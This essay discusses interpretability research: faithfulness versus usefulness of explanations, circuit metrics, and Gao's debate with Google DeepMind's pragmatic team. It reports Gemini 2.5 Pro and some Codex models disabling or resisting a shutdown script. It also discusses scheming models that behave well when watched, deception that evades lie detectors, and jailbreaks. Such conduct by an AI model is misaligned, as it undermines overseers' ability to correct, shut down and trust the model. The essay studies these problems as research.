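# Must explanations of neural networks be faithful to be useful?

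## What do "faithful" and "useful" mean for an explanation of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Engineers choose its overall shape and a training procedure, which then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well at its task. Nobody writes the rules it ends up following. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, developers do not need to understand how a finished network does what it does, and almost never do.

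Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks work. Its explanations can be sentences with some words highlighted, wiring diagrams, labels for small parts of a network, or paragraphs of prose. Some researchers hold that an explanation is good only if it accurately describes the network's computation. Others judge an explanation by what people can do with it. The two groups use the same few words, often in different senses.

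### What researchers explain, and in what form

When a network processes an input, each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights that stay fixed after training, and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input. A language model, which predicts the next word or word fragment (token) of a text, computes a new list of activations for every token at every layer. Anyone with access to the model can print them all, but a single entry in the list, which researchers call a neuron, rarely stands for a single thing. One neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text.

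An input attribution scores the parts of a model's input without describing what happens inside the model. To find out why a model labelled a film review negative, one can delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in that label falls, or use gradients to estimate the effect of all the words at once. The result is usually a heat map over the text. But Sharkey and colleagues cite tests in which some gradient methods produced maps that did not depend on the model at all.

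A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. It needs labelled examples, so it can find only properties its maker chose to look for. A linear probe also gives a direction in activation space associated with the property. Probes detect correlations, and a probe may succeed on activations that have no influence on the output, so its accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information.

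Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. Their designers start from the hypothesis that a network packs more concepts into its activations than there are neurons, and that only a few of these concepts are active at a time. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation vector x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each vᵢ is a fixed direction (a "feature"), fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on this input, b is a constant and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. Training penalises both the size of ε and the total activity, so most of the fᵢ come out as zero, and people try to name the rest by reading the passages that switch them on. In that study the dictionary held 64 times as many features as the vector had entries, and ε still accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. The loss can matter a good deal. When researchers replaced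 activations inside GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, as Sharkey and colleagues report.

To describe a circuit, researchers represent the network as a graph. Its nodes are components, such as attention heads (which move information between positions in the text) or SAE features, and its edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of this graph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In the most studied example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand to a subgraph of the model. The main tool here is intervention, in which researchers overwrite a component's activation, for example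 with the value it would have had if the sentence had contained other names, and check whether the answer changes. Overwriting a component to remove its contribution is called ablation.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. This might make the output more polite or make the model less likely to refuse. The direction may come from a probe, from an SAE, or from the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts. Steering becomes an explanation when someone attaches a meaning to the direction, such as "refusal", and offers the changed behaviour as evidence.

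Language models can also write explanations in ordinary prose. One model reads the passages that most activate a neuron or feature and proposes a label. Another uses the label to predict the activity on new passages, and the accuracy of those predictions is the label's grade. A model can also explain its own answers, either in a justification alongside the answer or in a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out beforehand. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a chain of thought can be coherent and still be a rationalisation after the fact.

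### Three standards that come apart

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties of explanations that much research on language processing conflated at the time. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. Most later work starts from these definitions. Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out.

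The usefulness of an explanation, which Sun calls utility, is how much it improves results on some separate task. For example, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They then had a person read the features the classifier relied on, and deleted those that looked irrelevant to the job. Accuracy on balanced data, which can be measured without anyone judging the explanation, rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent.

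An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, produces a sentence to explain each decision. Nothing in that training ties the sentence to the computation behind the decision. If the sentences read just as smoothly when the decision is wrong, they won't help anyone catch the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing explanation of it, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

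As an example of a useful but unfaithful explanation, they imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that look sensible and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens played no part in the model's reasoning. This map helps users because its highlights look plausible only when the model is right, but an explanation can be useful without being plausible too. Suppose the map marked random commas when the model was right and random full stops when it was wrong. Users would find neither persuasive, but anyone who noticed the pattern could tell when the model was wrong. These examples are artificial, but unfaithful explanations can be useful in ordinary settings too. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a diagnostic model that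 points a doctor to similar past cases, which may inform the doctor without revealing how the model works.

It is easiest to find an explanation that is faithful but neither convincing nor useful. A printout of every weight, with instructions for combining them, matches the network's computation at every step, but nobody finds it convincing or can do anything with it that they could not already do with the network. One might say the printout is not an explanation at all, but inaccuracy would not be the reason.

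Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither readers' approval of an explanation nor their performance with it is evidence that the explanation is faithful. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Performance will improve whenever convincing explanations happen to accompany correct answers, even if the explanations are unfaithful. This argument about performance concerns people deciding whether to accept a model's answer. It does not obviously apply when someone changes the network itself, by deleting a feature or adding a direction, because the result then depends on how the network responds and not on how persuasive the explanation is. A separate argument is needed to show whether success at such a task is evidence that the explanation is true.

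### The same answers, or the same answers for the same reasons

"Reflecting the model's reasoning" is ambiguous, because an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching how the model computes them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 + 7 makes 4. Researchers who took the network apart found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represents numbers as waves and adds them by rotation. A more obvious explanation is that the network adds the two numbers and subtracts one full turn if the sum goes past the end of the dial. That explanation gives the right output for every input, but it is false.

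The explanation that takes off a full turn is faithful to behaviour, since it gives the same outputs as the network. To be faithful to mechanism, it must also reach those outputs by the same steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines this as explanatory faithfulness. The explanation must be an algorithm with its own intermediate states, and it is faithful to the extent that its state sᵢ at each layer i closely matches the network's activations xᵢ at that layer, over a stated distribution of inputs.

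Much of the testing that Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed blurred this distinction by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption is useful in one direction, because an explanation that leads to different decisions from the model's has the reasoning wrong somewhere. The modular-addition network is a counterexample to the other direction, that models making the same predictions must reason in the same way.

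Comparing layer by layer has a weakness, because the layers an engineer chose may not line up with the steps of the computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares component by component. It requires the explanation of each component to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild what that component does, to within a tolerance ε. An explanation that meets this condition for every component is also faithful to the behaviour of the whole network, but an explanation can be faithful to that behaviour without meeting the condition. The condition also rules out true but uninformative descriptions, such as "this part is a mathematical function". Whether an explanation passes still depends on the inputs tested. Matching a component under interventions is a stronger result than matching it on ordinary text, and only a match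 under interventions is evidence about what causes what.

### The circuit score

For circuits, the usual measure of faithfulness is a single fraction:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is performance on the task, often the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one, averaged over many inputs. M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. Marks and colleagues ablate a component by fixing it at its average value over the data, so m(∅) represents how the model would perform with information about the kind of task but none about the particular input.

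Suppose m(∅) = 0, m(M) = 4 and m(C) = 3.6. The score is (3.6 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.9, so the circuit alone recovers 90% of the performance lost when everything is ablated.

The circuit could score that 0.9 without resembling the model on any input. Since m is an average, the circuit might reach 5.2 on half the inputs and only 2.0 on the other half. Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that circuits can approximate a model's average performance well but its behaviour on single inputs badly. The rest of the network might also be able to do the task without the circuit, so researchers ablate the circuit and score what remains. By the standard in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit gets 1 on the first test and 0 on this one. A circuit's score also has to be judged against its size, because the whole network scores exactly 1, and against chance.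 To check for luck, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and all 75 scored higher than every random set.

The score also depends on the baseline m(∅), which was zero in the example. If m(∅) were 2 and the other two values stayed the same, the same circuit would score 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. The value of m(∅) depends on how one ablates. One can replace activations with zeros, averages, or values from another sentence, and can ablate whole components or only particular connections between them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices and show that seven earlier studies each used a different combination of them. Seemingly minor changes altered the scores a great deal. They conclude that a score reflects the experimenter's method as well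 as the circuit, and that the method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

The score can also exceed 1. Some components work against the right answer, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model. For example, m(C) = 4.4 would give a score of 1.1. Whether that is a success depends on the aim. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use "faithfulness" both for locating the components that help and for locating every component that matters, including harmful ones. They split the score into two, each averaged over circuits of many sizes: one rewards high performance and the other rewards staying close to 1.

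All of these compare outputs. The circuit consists of real parts of the network, unlike the clock-face story, but a score of 0.9 doesn't show what each part does. Working that out is a separate step, which tends to be easier with a small circuit. To describe how a small language model makes a verb agree with a distant subject, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for inclusion until 86 nodes remained, few enough to label by hand, but that circuit scored 0.21.

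Two measures of faithfulness can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this can happen with any two of three common measures for input attributions.

### Useful for what?

Whether an explanation is useful depends on what it is used for, and most of the dispute concerns four uses. One is predicting what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, which makes usefulness part of understanding.

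People also use explanations to edit and steer networks. They change the weights or activations to get different behaviour, and can soon check whether they got it.

Auditing is a search for a hidden goal, and debugging is a search for the source of an error. False leads are acceptable in these searches if someone follows them up. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a detector that cannot distinguish features that recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. Because it flags both, it can still help an auditor catch the mechanisms.

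An unfaithful explanation is less acceptable when it supports a safety claim. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In that argument, an explanation is a premise about how the network will behave in conditions that testers have not reproduced. If the premise is false, there may be no outside result to reveal the error until the system is in use.

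## Why do some researchers insist on faithfulness while others judge by results?

Some researchers hold every explanation of a network to the standard of a safety case, which needs true premises. Others answer that nobody can describe a large network completely, and that partial descriptions are already useful.

### Rudin's argument against stand-ins

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for strict faithfulness in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), which concerns decisions such as who gets bail. In such settings, developers often train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complicated one and gives readable reasons for its outputs. If the surrogate agreed with the original on every input, nobody would need the original, since the surrogate would make the same decisions and people could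 read it. So if the original is worth keeping, the surrogate must disagree with it on some inputs, and in those cases it gives reasons for a decision the original did not make.

A surrogate that matches 90 per cent of the decisions is wrong about the other 10 per cent. Running both models and comparing their outputs would catch those cases, but Rudin also distrusts the cases where the two agree, because two models can reach the same answer from different information. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that the simple model relied on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend on age in a nonlinear way that the simple model could not fit.

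The argument works against any explanation meant to replace the whole model, but it is weaker against a claim about one part of a model. The claim that a particular attention head in GPT-2 copies the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence is true or false of that head, and it isn't meant to replace the model. It omits almost everything else about GPT-2, but that doesn't make it wrong about the head. A perfect explanation can also be useful even if it makes the model redundant. People could already add on a clock face when researchers analyzed the modular-addition network, but the researchers still learned something by finding that the network used a Fourier method.

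Rudin responds to the point about omission by arguing that an explanation can leave out so much that it no longer explains anything. She shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look much the same. Each may be accurate about which pixels mattered, but neither explains why the network chose the husky label.

Her remedy is to train a model that people can understand in the first place. This is realistic when the data is a table of defendants or patients, but much harder for language models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a Google DeepMind team, reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models. Anyone who accepts Rudin's doubts about surrogates and still wants to understand such a model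 has to explain the network itself, part by part.

### Gao's case for understanding the whole network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to do that, and its most ambitious aim is to understand a network completely. Leo Gao (2025) defends this aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, four days after the DeepMind team announced it was giving up the aim.

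Gao begins with hypotheses that can predict the same behaviour. A scheming model, which pursues its own aims while appearing cooperative, would behave well whenever it expected to be watched. A model with no such aims would also behave well. Testers who see only outputs can't tell the two apart unless the scheming model makes a mistake. He compares this to fixing a program by adding print statements, each of which gives a few bits of possibly misleading information. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly, often finds that several assumptions were wrong at once.

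Gao also argues that researchers need to know which of their methods will carry over to future AI systems, which will probably differ a good deal from today's. He gives the analogy of someone who repairs software by toggling settings until it works. The repair may hold for years or fail at the next update, and that person can't tell which. Someone who knows why a method works can say which changes would break it, and may get a warning before it fails.

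These arguments explain why understanding would be valuable but leave open whether researchers are getting closer to it, and critics of ambitious work often complain that nobody can tell. Gao thinks the available measurements are better than these critics suggest. Researchers can replace a feature's real values in the running network with the values its label predicts, and see how much worse the network performs. They can also test a proposed explanation of a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation has missed something.

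Gao concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. He thinks this shows that methods can improve a great deal before they reach the limits of the tests. It also means that the strictest tests cannot yet rank one method above another, so researchers fall back on weaker ones, which have the faults described earlier, including scores that shift with the choice of ablation. Gao also admits that few people want to write papers that pass harder tests, because the circuits they report often look no more impressive than older ones. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

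As evidence of progress, he compares two circuits. The 2022 circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 internal channels, and its discoverers did not try to explain the layers between the attention steps, the network's other main component. Gao's group has since trained models in which most of the weights are zero, and in these it can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its test was also somewhat stricter, because it replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over the model's whole training text, whereas earlier work used averages over the task's own sentences.

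As Gao says, the comparison is not quite fair, because his group built new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one. Randomly chosen parts of these models are also much harder to read than the parts in the published circuits. Gao hopes the work will lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that what researchers learn from it will help them build an interpretable GPT-2. Nobody has yet shown that lessons from small models apply at that scale.

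### Why the DeepMind team changed course

The DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, had shared Gao's goal. Earlier in 2025 the podcaster Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had was "probably dead". The December post gives several reasons. Complete reverse-engineering still looked far off. When researchers disable one component of a network, others often compensate, so an important component can look idle. Sparse autoencoders left an error that remained as researchers made them larger. Most of the behaviours that now worry people also arise over long chains of thought and many actions, while most techniques deal with a single pass through the network.

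The team worried mainly that researchers fool themselves. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, and judged the improvements by how closely an SAE reproduced a model's activations for a given number of active features. Zero error would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a smaller, nonzero error meant or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team says that in the first six months it learned little about whether SAEs gave an interpretable account of activations. It learned far more once it tried them on practical tasks. The results were mostly disappointing, though SAEs did help find things nobody had thought to look for.

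Google DeepMind's researchers therefore recommend that every project have a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can yet test directly. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, one proxy is to try to suppress that behaviour in a current model, as researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, had done by steering. The post suggests asking whether success on the proxy would really make you believe you had made progress towards the goal, and choosing a different task if it wouldn't.

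Those who judge by results add that partial understanding has already been useful. Researchers have extracted a hidden goal from a model trained to have one, and have found models planning ahead, without a full account of either network. Those who judge by results think a network contains some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They attribute these successes to the legible part, and are content to ignore the rest or to put a limit on how much it can matter.

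That choice affects which problems the team takes on. Google DeepMind's companion post on research directions concedes that interpretability is weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it favours uses that do not need high confidence. Finding out why a model did one suspicious thing needs only enough evidence about that event, while proving the model safe in every situation would need a complete account. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* had already suggested a similar standard. It says high reliability may be out of reach for any method, and values interpretability as one more signal whose errors differ from those of other tests.

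The last part of the programme is method minimalism, which means starting with the simplest technique that might work, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe or steering, and building something new only when those have failed. The team's example is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models. The model worked through maths problems on a computer and was warned that the machine would shut down if the model asked for the next problem before finishing them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, occasionally even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

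The researchers read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that its apparent self-preservation came from confusion about whether the instruction to finish the problems or the one to permit shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, the model complied every time. They did not go on to look inside the network.

The case supports both sides. With little effort, the team got an answer whose prediction came true. But a model with a hidden drive to keep running might also comply once the instruction was unambiguous, and Gao thinks behaviour cannot settle this kind of ambiguity. Palisade, a research organisation that studies the same behaviour, also later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team suspects that models trained for coding treat the script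 as a puzzle, but it could not check this because it has no access to the models' internals.

### Does the pivot discourage basic science?

A commenter named Richard started the longest argument in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. He doubts that anyone finds deep truths by first asking which project will have the most impact within ten years. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change, especially before they had the theories, and if they had been required to justify every project in advance, they would have had to work on something else.

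In its appendix of objections, the team partly concedes this. Its members disagree about how much undirected work the field needs, but they agree that some should continue. Their claim is about the next researcher to join. They think curiosity-driven work attracts more people than its value warrants because researchers enjoy it most. They also allow exploration without a proxy task if the researcher sets a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looks for a task on which the finding makes a difference. Researchers may extend the limit, but they must do so deliberately.

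Two weeks seems short for the kind of discovery Richard has in mind. The post itself describes an exception, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which carried out the steering work mentioned above. The team prefers to play with a puzzling behaviour until it makes sense. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help along the way. The DeepMind researchers put his success down to unusually good judgement and to settings that few others had explored, and they advise most readers not to count on having either.

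There is some evidence that understanding neural networks brings benefits nobody planned. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) lists cases to answer the complaint that interpretability has contributed nothing to progress in AI. One is the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Potts credits it with leading to better state space models, a family of language models built without the usual attention mechanism. He also cites a 2013 method for showing what an image classifier responds to, which its inventors used to find a better classifier. These are good examples of Richard's point, but the benefit in each was a more capable model. They don't show whether similar discoveries would make a model safer.

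In later comments, Richard distinguishes engineering, where people adjust models until they behave better, from science that could reveal something basic about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a method will work. He fears that pragmatic work aims at engineering and may drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin, another commenter, replied that nearly all progress comes from small practical improvements, and that these can reduce the danger a good deal even if nobody can certify beforehand that they have solved the problem. Their disagreement turned out to be about how reliably piecemeal work makes things better. Richard suspects that much of it is not clearly beneficial and may do as much harm as good. Rohin expects it to help on average, though he accepts that any one project could backfire.

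### Do metrics crowd out understanding?

Yogesh makes a different complaint in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. He describes two standards for judging interpretability research. One is what researchers have learned about how a model works, and the other is whether a method improved a chosen result, such as how often the model deceives. A method can do well by either standard and badly by the other. Yogesh expects a field that uses both to end up using only the second, since an improved number is much easier to show to others than an insight.

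Interpretability would also be at a disadvantage if judged by results. Working with activations takes time and equipment that black-box methods don't need, because they ignore the model's internals and change only the prompt or the training data. An interpretability project may therefore lose to a less demanding method, and one that would have taught researchers something may be dropped because its numbers did not improve. Yogesh advises researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

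Yogesh's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations. Its inventors admit that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description, and that the describing model may report structure that is not there. Yogesh concludes that the technique does not provide understanding and may also fail as a safety tool. His first conclusion seems right if understanding means knowing the mechanism. Whether the technique fails as a safety tool depends on how often the descriptions are wrong and whether anyone checks them, which only testing can settle.

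The DeepMind team accepts part of the criticism about simpler methods and isn't troubled by it. The team thinks researchers should use prompting when it solves the problem. It was surprised by how well black-box methods performed, and found that working with internals was not inherently more rigorous. It advises researchers to choose problems where internals are likely to help, but still to try every method, because they may have misjudged the problem. Yogesh thinks this serves interpretability poorly, but the team does not see protecting interpretability as its job.

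The post has a better defence against the charge of crowding out understanding than Yogesh allows. It separates projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute an understanding of some behaviour. A new method has to beat simple alternatives, while an explanation of a behaviour only has to yield a prediction that could have failed. But the post also argues that most contributions that matter for safety will be methods, because today's models differ so much from future ones. A researcher who follows that advice will spend most of their time trying to beat other methods, which is the work Yogesh expects to crowd out understanding.

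*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes two years of work by Google DeepMind's safety team, which includes Nanda's group. The team has kept the pragmatic approach. It helped put probes into Google's working systems as a defence against misuse, and it has developed what it calls model forensics, the investigation of suspicious behaviour to find out whether the model intended harm. Probes can serve as alarms even if no one understands the activations they read, whereas forensics tries to find the true cause of an event. Although its earlier results with SAEs were disappointing, Nanda's group went on to release SAEs for outside researchers.

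### When the proxy stops tracking the goal

The DeepMind post itself warns that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Its example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model's reasoning contains an open admission, such as a remark that it ought to lie. The detector would get an excellent score on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived strategically. The team advises researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own proxies, ask how success on the task could fail to serve the goal, test on different data, and replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal.

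In the review *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2026), Sohybe Amer otherwise supports the pivot but considers this advice the weak point of the whole programme. He asks how anyone would know that a proxy had stopped tracking its target. He regards the team's remedy as a good habit rather than a method, and thinks developing a method is the field's main unfinished task.

Researchers use proxy tasks because they cannot test the real goal, which concerns models that do not exist yet. They can therefore compare proxies with each other, but not with the goal. If two proxies that should measure the same thing disagree, at least one of them fails to measure it, but even if they agree, both could be wrong in the same way, for example because all of today's models are bad at hiding their reasoning.

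Gao could fairly reply that someone with a faithful explanation of the lie detector would see that it responds to admissions, without waiting for it to fail. But his own measures are also subject to Goodhart's law. People also optimise a circuit's faithfulness score, and a high average can hide poor matches on individual inputs. Gao expects to find flaws in his metrics and replace them with stronger ones, and the DeepMind team proposes to do the same with its tasks.

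### Is full understanding attainable?

One commenter on Gao's post challenged the goal of "full understanding" by asking what it could mean. If it means that one person could answer any question about the system without handing the work to another system, the commenter thinks it is impossible, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all.

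The commenter thinks that looking up only the details that matter for a given question also fails, even for a person with plenty of time. To be sure of an answer, the person must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would overturn it, which again requires knowing the whole network. A supporter could ask only for good arguments short of proof. The commenter used to be more hopeful about that, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make such arguments difficult in practice. The commenter also asks how ambitious interpretability would then differ from the pragmatic kind.

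The middle step is too strong. Researchers can sometimes show, without describing the rest of a network, that it does not matter. Gao's group does this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour survives. This rules out hidden structure that affects behaviour on the tested inputs, but not structure that stays inactive until some rare input arrives, such as a trigger phrase that nobody thought to try. The most important safety questions concern this inactive structure, so the objection still has force there.

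Gao had already conceded in his post that full understanding may be impossible. He defends the attempt as a bet, because he thinks research is for large bets and few offer a larger benefit if they succeed. The commenter largely agrees about what people should do, and wants the ambitious projects to continue because they may produce new tools and are more likely to carry over to very different systems. But the commenter dislikes an argument that starts from how good it would be to have something that probably cannot exist.

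Another commenter defended the ambitious programme without assuming it would fully succeed. If developers use an interpretability signal to correct or select their models, they favour models whose internals do not trigger it, and in time the signal stops working. Developers can slow this down, for instance by using the signal only to choose between models and never training directly against it. The commenter argues that deeper understanding would let developers find and fix the cause of a problem, and may also be harder to evade. The claim about evasion is a conjecture, since nobody yet has the deeper understanding needed to test it.

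### What the two sides share, and where they differ

Both sides want experiments that could prove them wrong, and both fault earlier work for lacking them. Neither expects a complete account of a large model soon. Google DeepMind's post describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't argue that anyone should stop, while Gao grants that open exploration and quick feedback are both valuable. The judge-by-results side also relies on claims about faithfulness. Shah and Farquhar defend reading a model's chain of thought even though it is frequently unfaithful. They argue that it tends to be unfaithful on easy tasks, which the model could do without it, and that on hard tasks the model needs the written reasoning to succeed, so that reasoning has to contain the relevant information. They defend the tool as useful, but they think it is useful because it reflects the model's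 computation in the cases that matter.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as progress. Gao treats a more faithful circuit as progress in itself, even though the practical benefit may come much later. The DeepMind team would judge reverse-engineering by what people can do with it, and no longer accepts a smaller approximation error as evidence of progress. The team's experience with SAEs is a good reason to be cautious about error scores, but it is weaker evidence against Gao's tests. Those tests check whether a stated explanation can replace the real activations, which requires more than a close reconstruction.

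They also disagree about how AI will develop. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, takes seriously the possibility that very capable AI will arrive in two to five, and expects the first dangerous systems to look broadly like today's language models. If that is right, a method that works now has a fair chance of working when it is needed, even if nobody fully understands why it works. Gao expects later systems to be very different, so he puts more value on knowing why a method works. Experiments on current models can't settle which forecast is right.

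The remaining disagreement is about the part of the network that nobody has explained. The DeepMind team thinks it is mostly a tail of messy rules of thumb, which researchers can ignore or limit while they study the structure they can interpret. Gao's worry about scheming is a reason to study the unexplained part anyway, because if a model had learned to hide its aims, they would be there.

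## Do explanations describe something real in the network, or are they only instruments?

Philosophers asked this question about physics long before neural networks existed. Their usual example is the electron, which nobody has seen. A realist thinks that electrons exist and that a good theory of them is at least approximately true. An instrumentalist treats the theory as a device for predicting what laboratory equipment will show, and sees no need to believe that electrons exist.

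Interpretability researchers face the same choice when they claim, for example, that a direction in a model's activations represents the refusal of harmful requests. Suppose they find the direction, r, by taking the model's average activations on harmful requests and subtracting its average on harmless ones. Suppose also that activity along r is high when the model refuses, that adding r makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing r makes it answer harmful ones. Then r is useful, but it is less clear what else must be true for r to represent refusal.

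Any list of numbers of the right length is a direction, so the existence of r doesn't show that it describes something real in the network. In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Dennett compares an object's centre of gravity with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Both points exist in the same sense, but physicists have a use only for the first. The question is whether r is more like the centre of gravity or the sock centre.

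### Accepting a theory without believing it

An instrumentalist treats "r represents refusal" as shorthand for the three results above, and sees nothing further to establish if those results hold on enough new requests.

Bas van Fraassen proposed a subtler position, constructive empiricism, in 1980. Reading notes published as *Hacking’s definition of Scientific-realism and anti-realism* explain how it differs from instrumentalism. Instrumentalists deny that theories should be taken literally, whereas constructive empiricists take them literally, as true or false, but think we can make sense of science without believing what they imply about unobservable things. On this view, accepting a theory means believing only that it is empirically adequate, which means that everything it implies about observable things is true.

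This is more demanding than it seems, because it covers observations that nobody has made. Anyone who accepts the claim about r on these terms expects it to hold for requests in untested languages and formats.

The line between observable and unobservable is also hard to draw in a network. Software can print every activation, but the printout doesn't show that a particular number stands for refusal. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore compares a network's features to subatomic particles, which researchers also have to posit to explain what they see.

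Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that the fundamental laws of physics are useful without being literally true. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the total force between two bodies only if no other force, such as an electric one, acts between them. But she did not conclude that the causes physicists describe are fictions. Someone who applied her view to the direction r would distrust a general law such as "the model refuses whenever activity along r passes a threshold", since other parts of the network also affect refusal. They could still accept that r contributes to refusal if researchers had isolated its effect and stated the conditions under which they found it.

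### Hacking's electrons

Ian Hacking became a realist when he heard about a search for quarks, particles whose charge is a fraction of the electron's. Oddly Influenced (2025), a blog, quotes the passage from his 1983 book. The experimenters gradually changed the charge on a tiny ball of niobium suspended in a magnetic field. If the charge passed from negative to positive at a third of an electron's charge instead of at zero, there was a loose quark on the ball. A friend told Hacking that they changed the charge by spraying the ball with positrons or electrons, and he concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real".

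Despite this slogan, being able to add r to a model's activations is not enough to show that r is real. Researchers can add any direction, even a random one, and a large enough amount will change what the model does. Hacking's considered view was stricter than the slogan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity*, he worried that changing the charge on a ball was not enough reason to believe in electrons, because it uses only one of their properties. He thought people become convinced when they build devices that use several well-understood properties of electrons to investigate more hypothetical parts of nature. In the niobium experiment, the physicists were sure of the electrons but not of the quarks.

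By this standard, researchers would have to understand r's effects well enough to use it to study something else. They might study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. If a jailbreak works by lowering activity along r, then restoring that activity should bring the refusal back. If the model still answers, the jailbreak must work at least partly in some other way. In either case, researchers would learn something about jailbreaks by using r as a tool, as the physicists used electrons.

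Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, calls such entities "instruments not for thinking but for doing". He thinks using something as an instrument is the best evidence that it is real, so "real" and "instrument" aren't alternatives. But this is evidence that the thing exists, not that every theory about it is true. As *Reinventing Certainty* explains, Hacking is a realist only about unobservable things that he thinks will survive most changes of theory. Researchers could be right that r does something consistent but wrong to call it refusal. It might represent that a request is dangerous, which then leads the model to refuse.

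### Dennett's patterns

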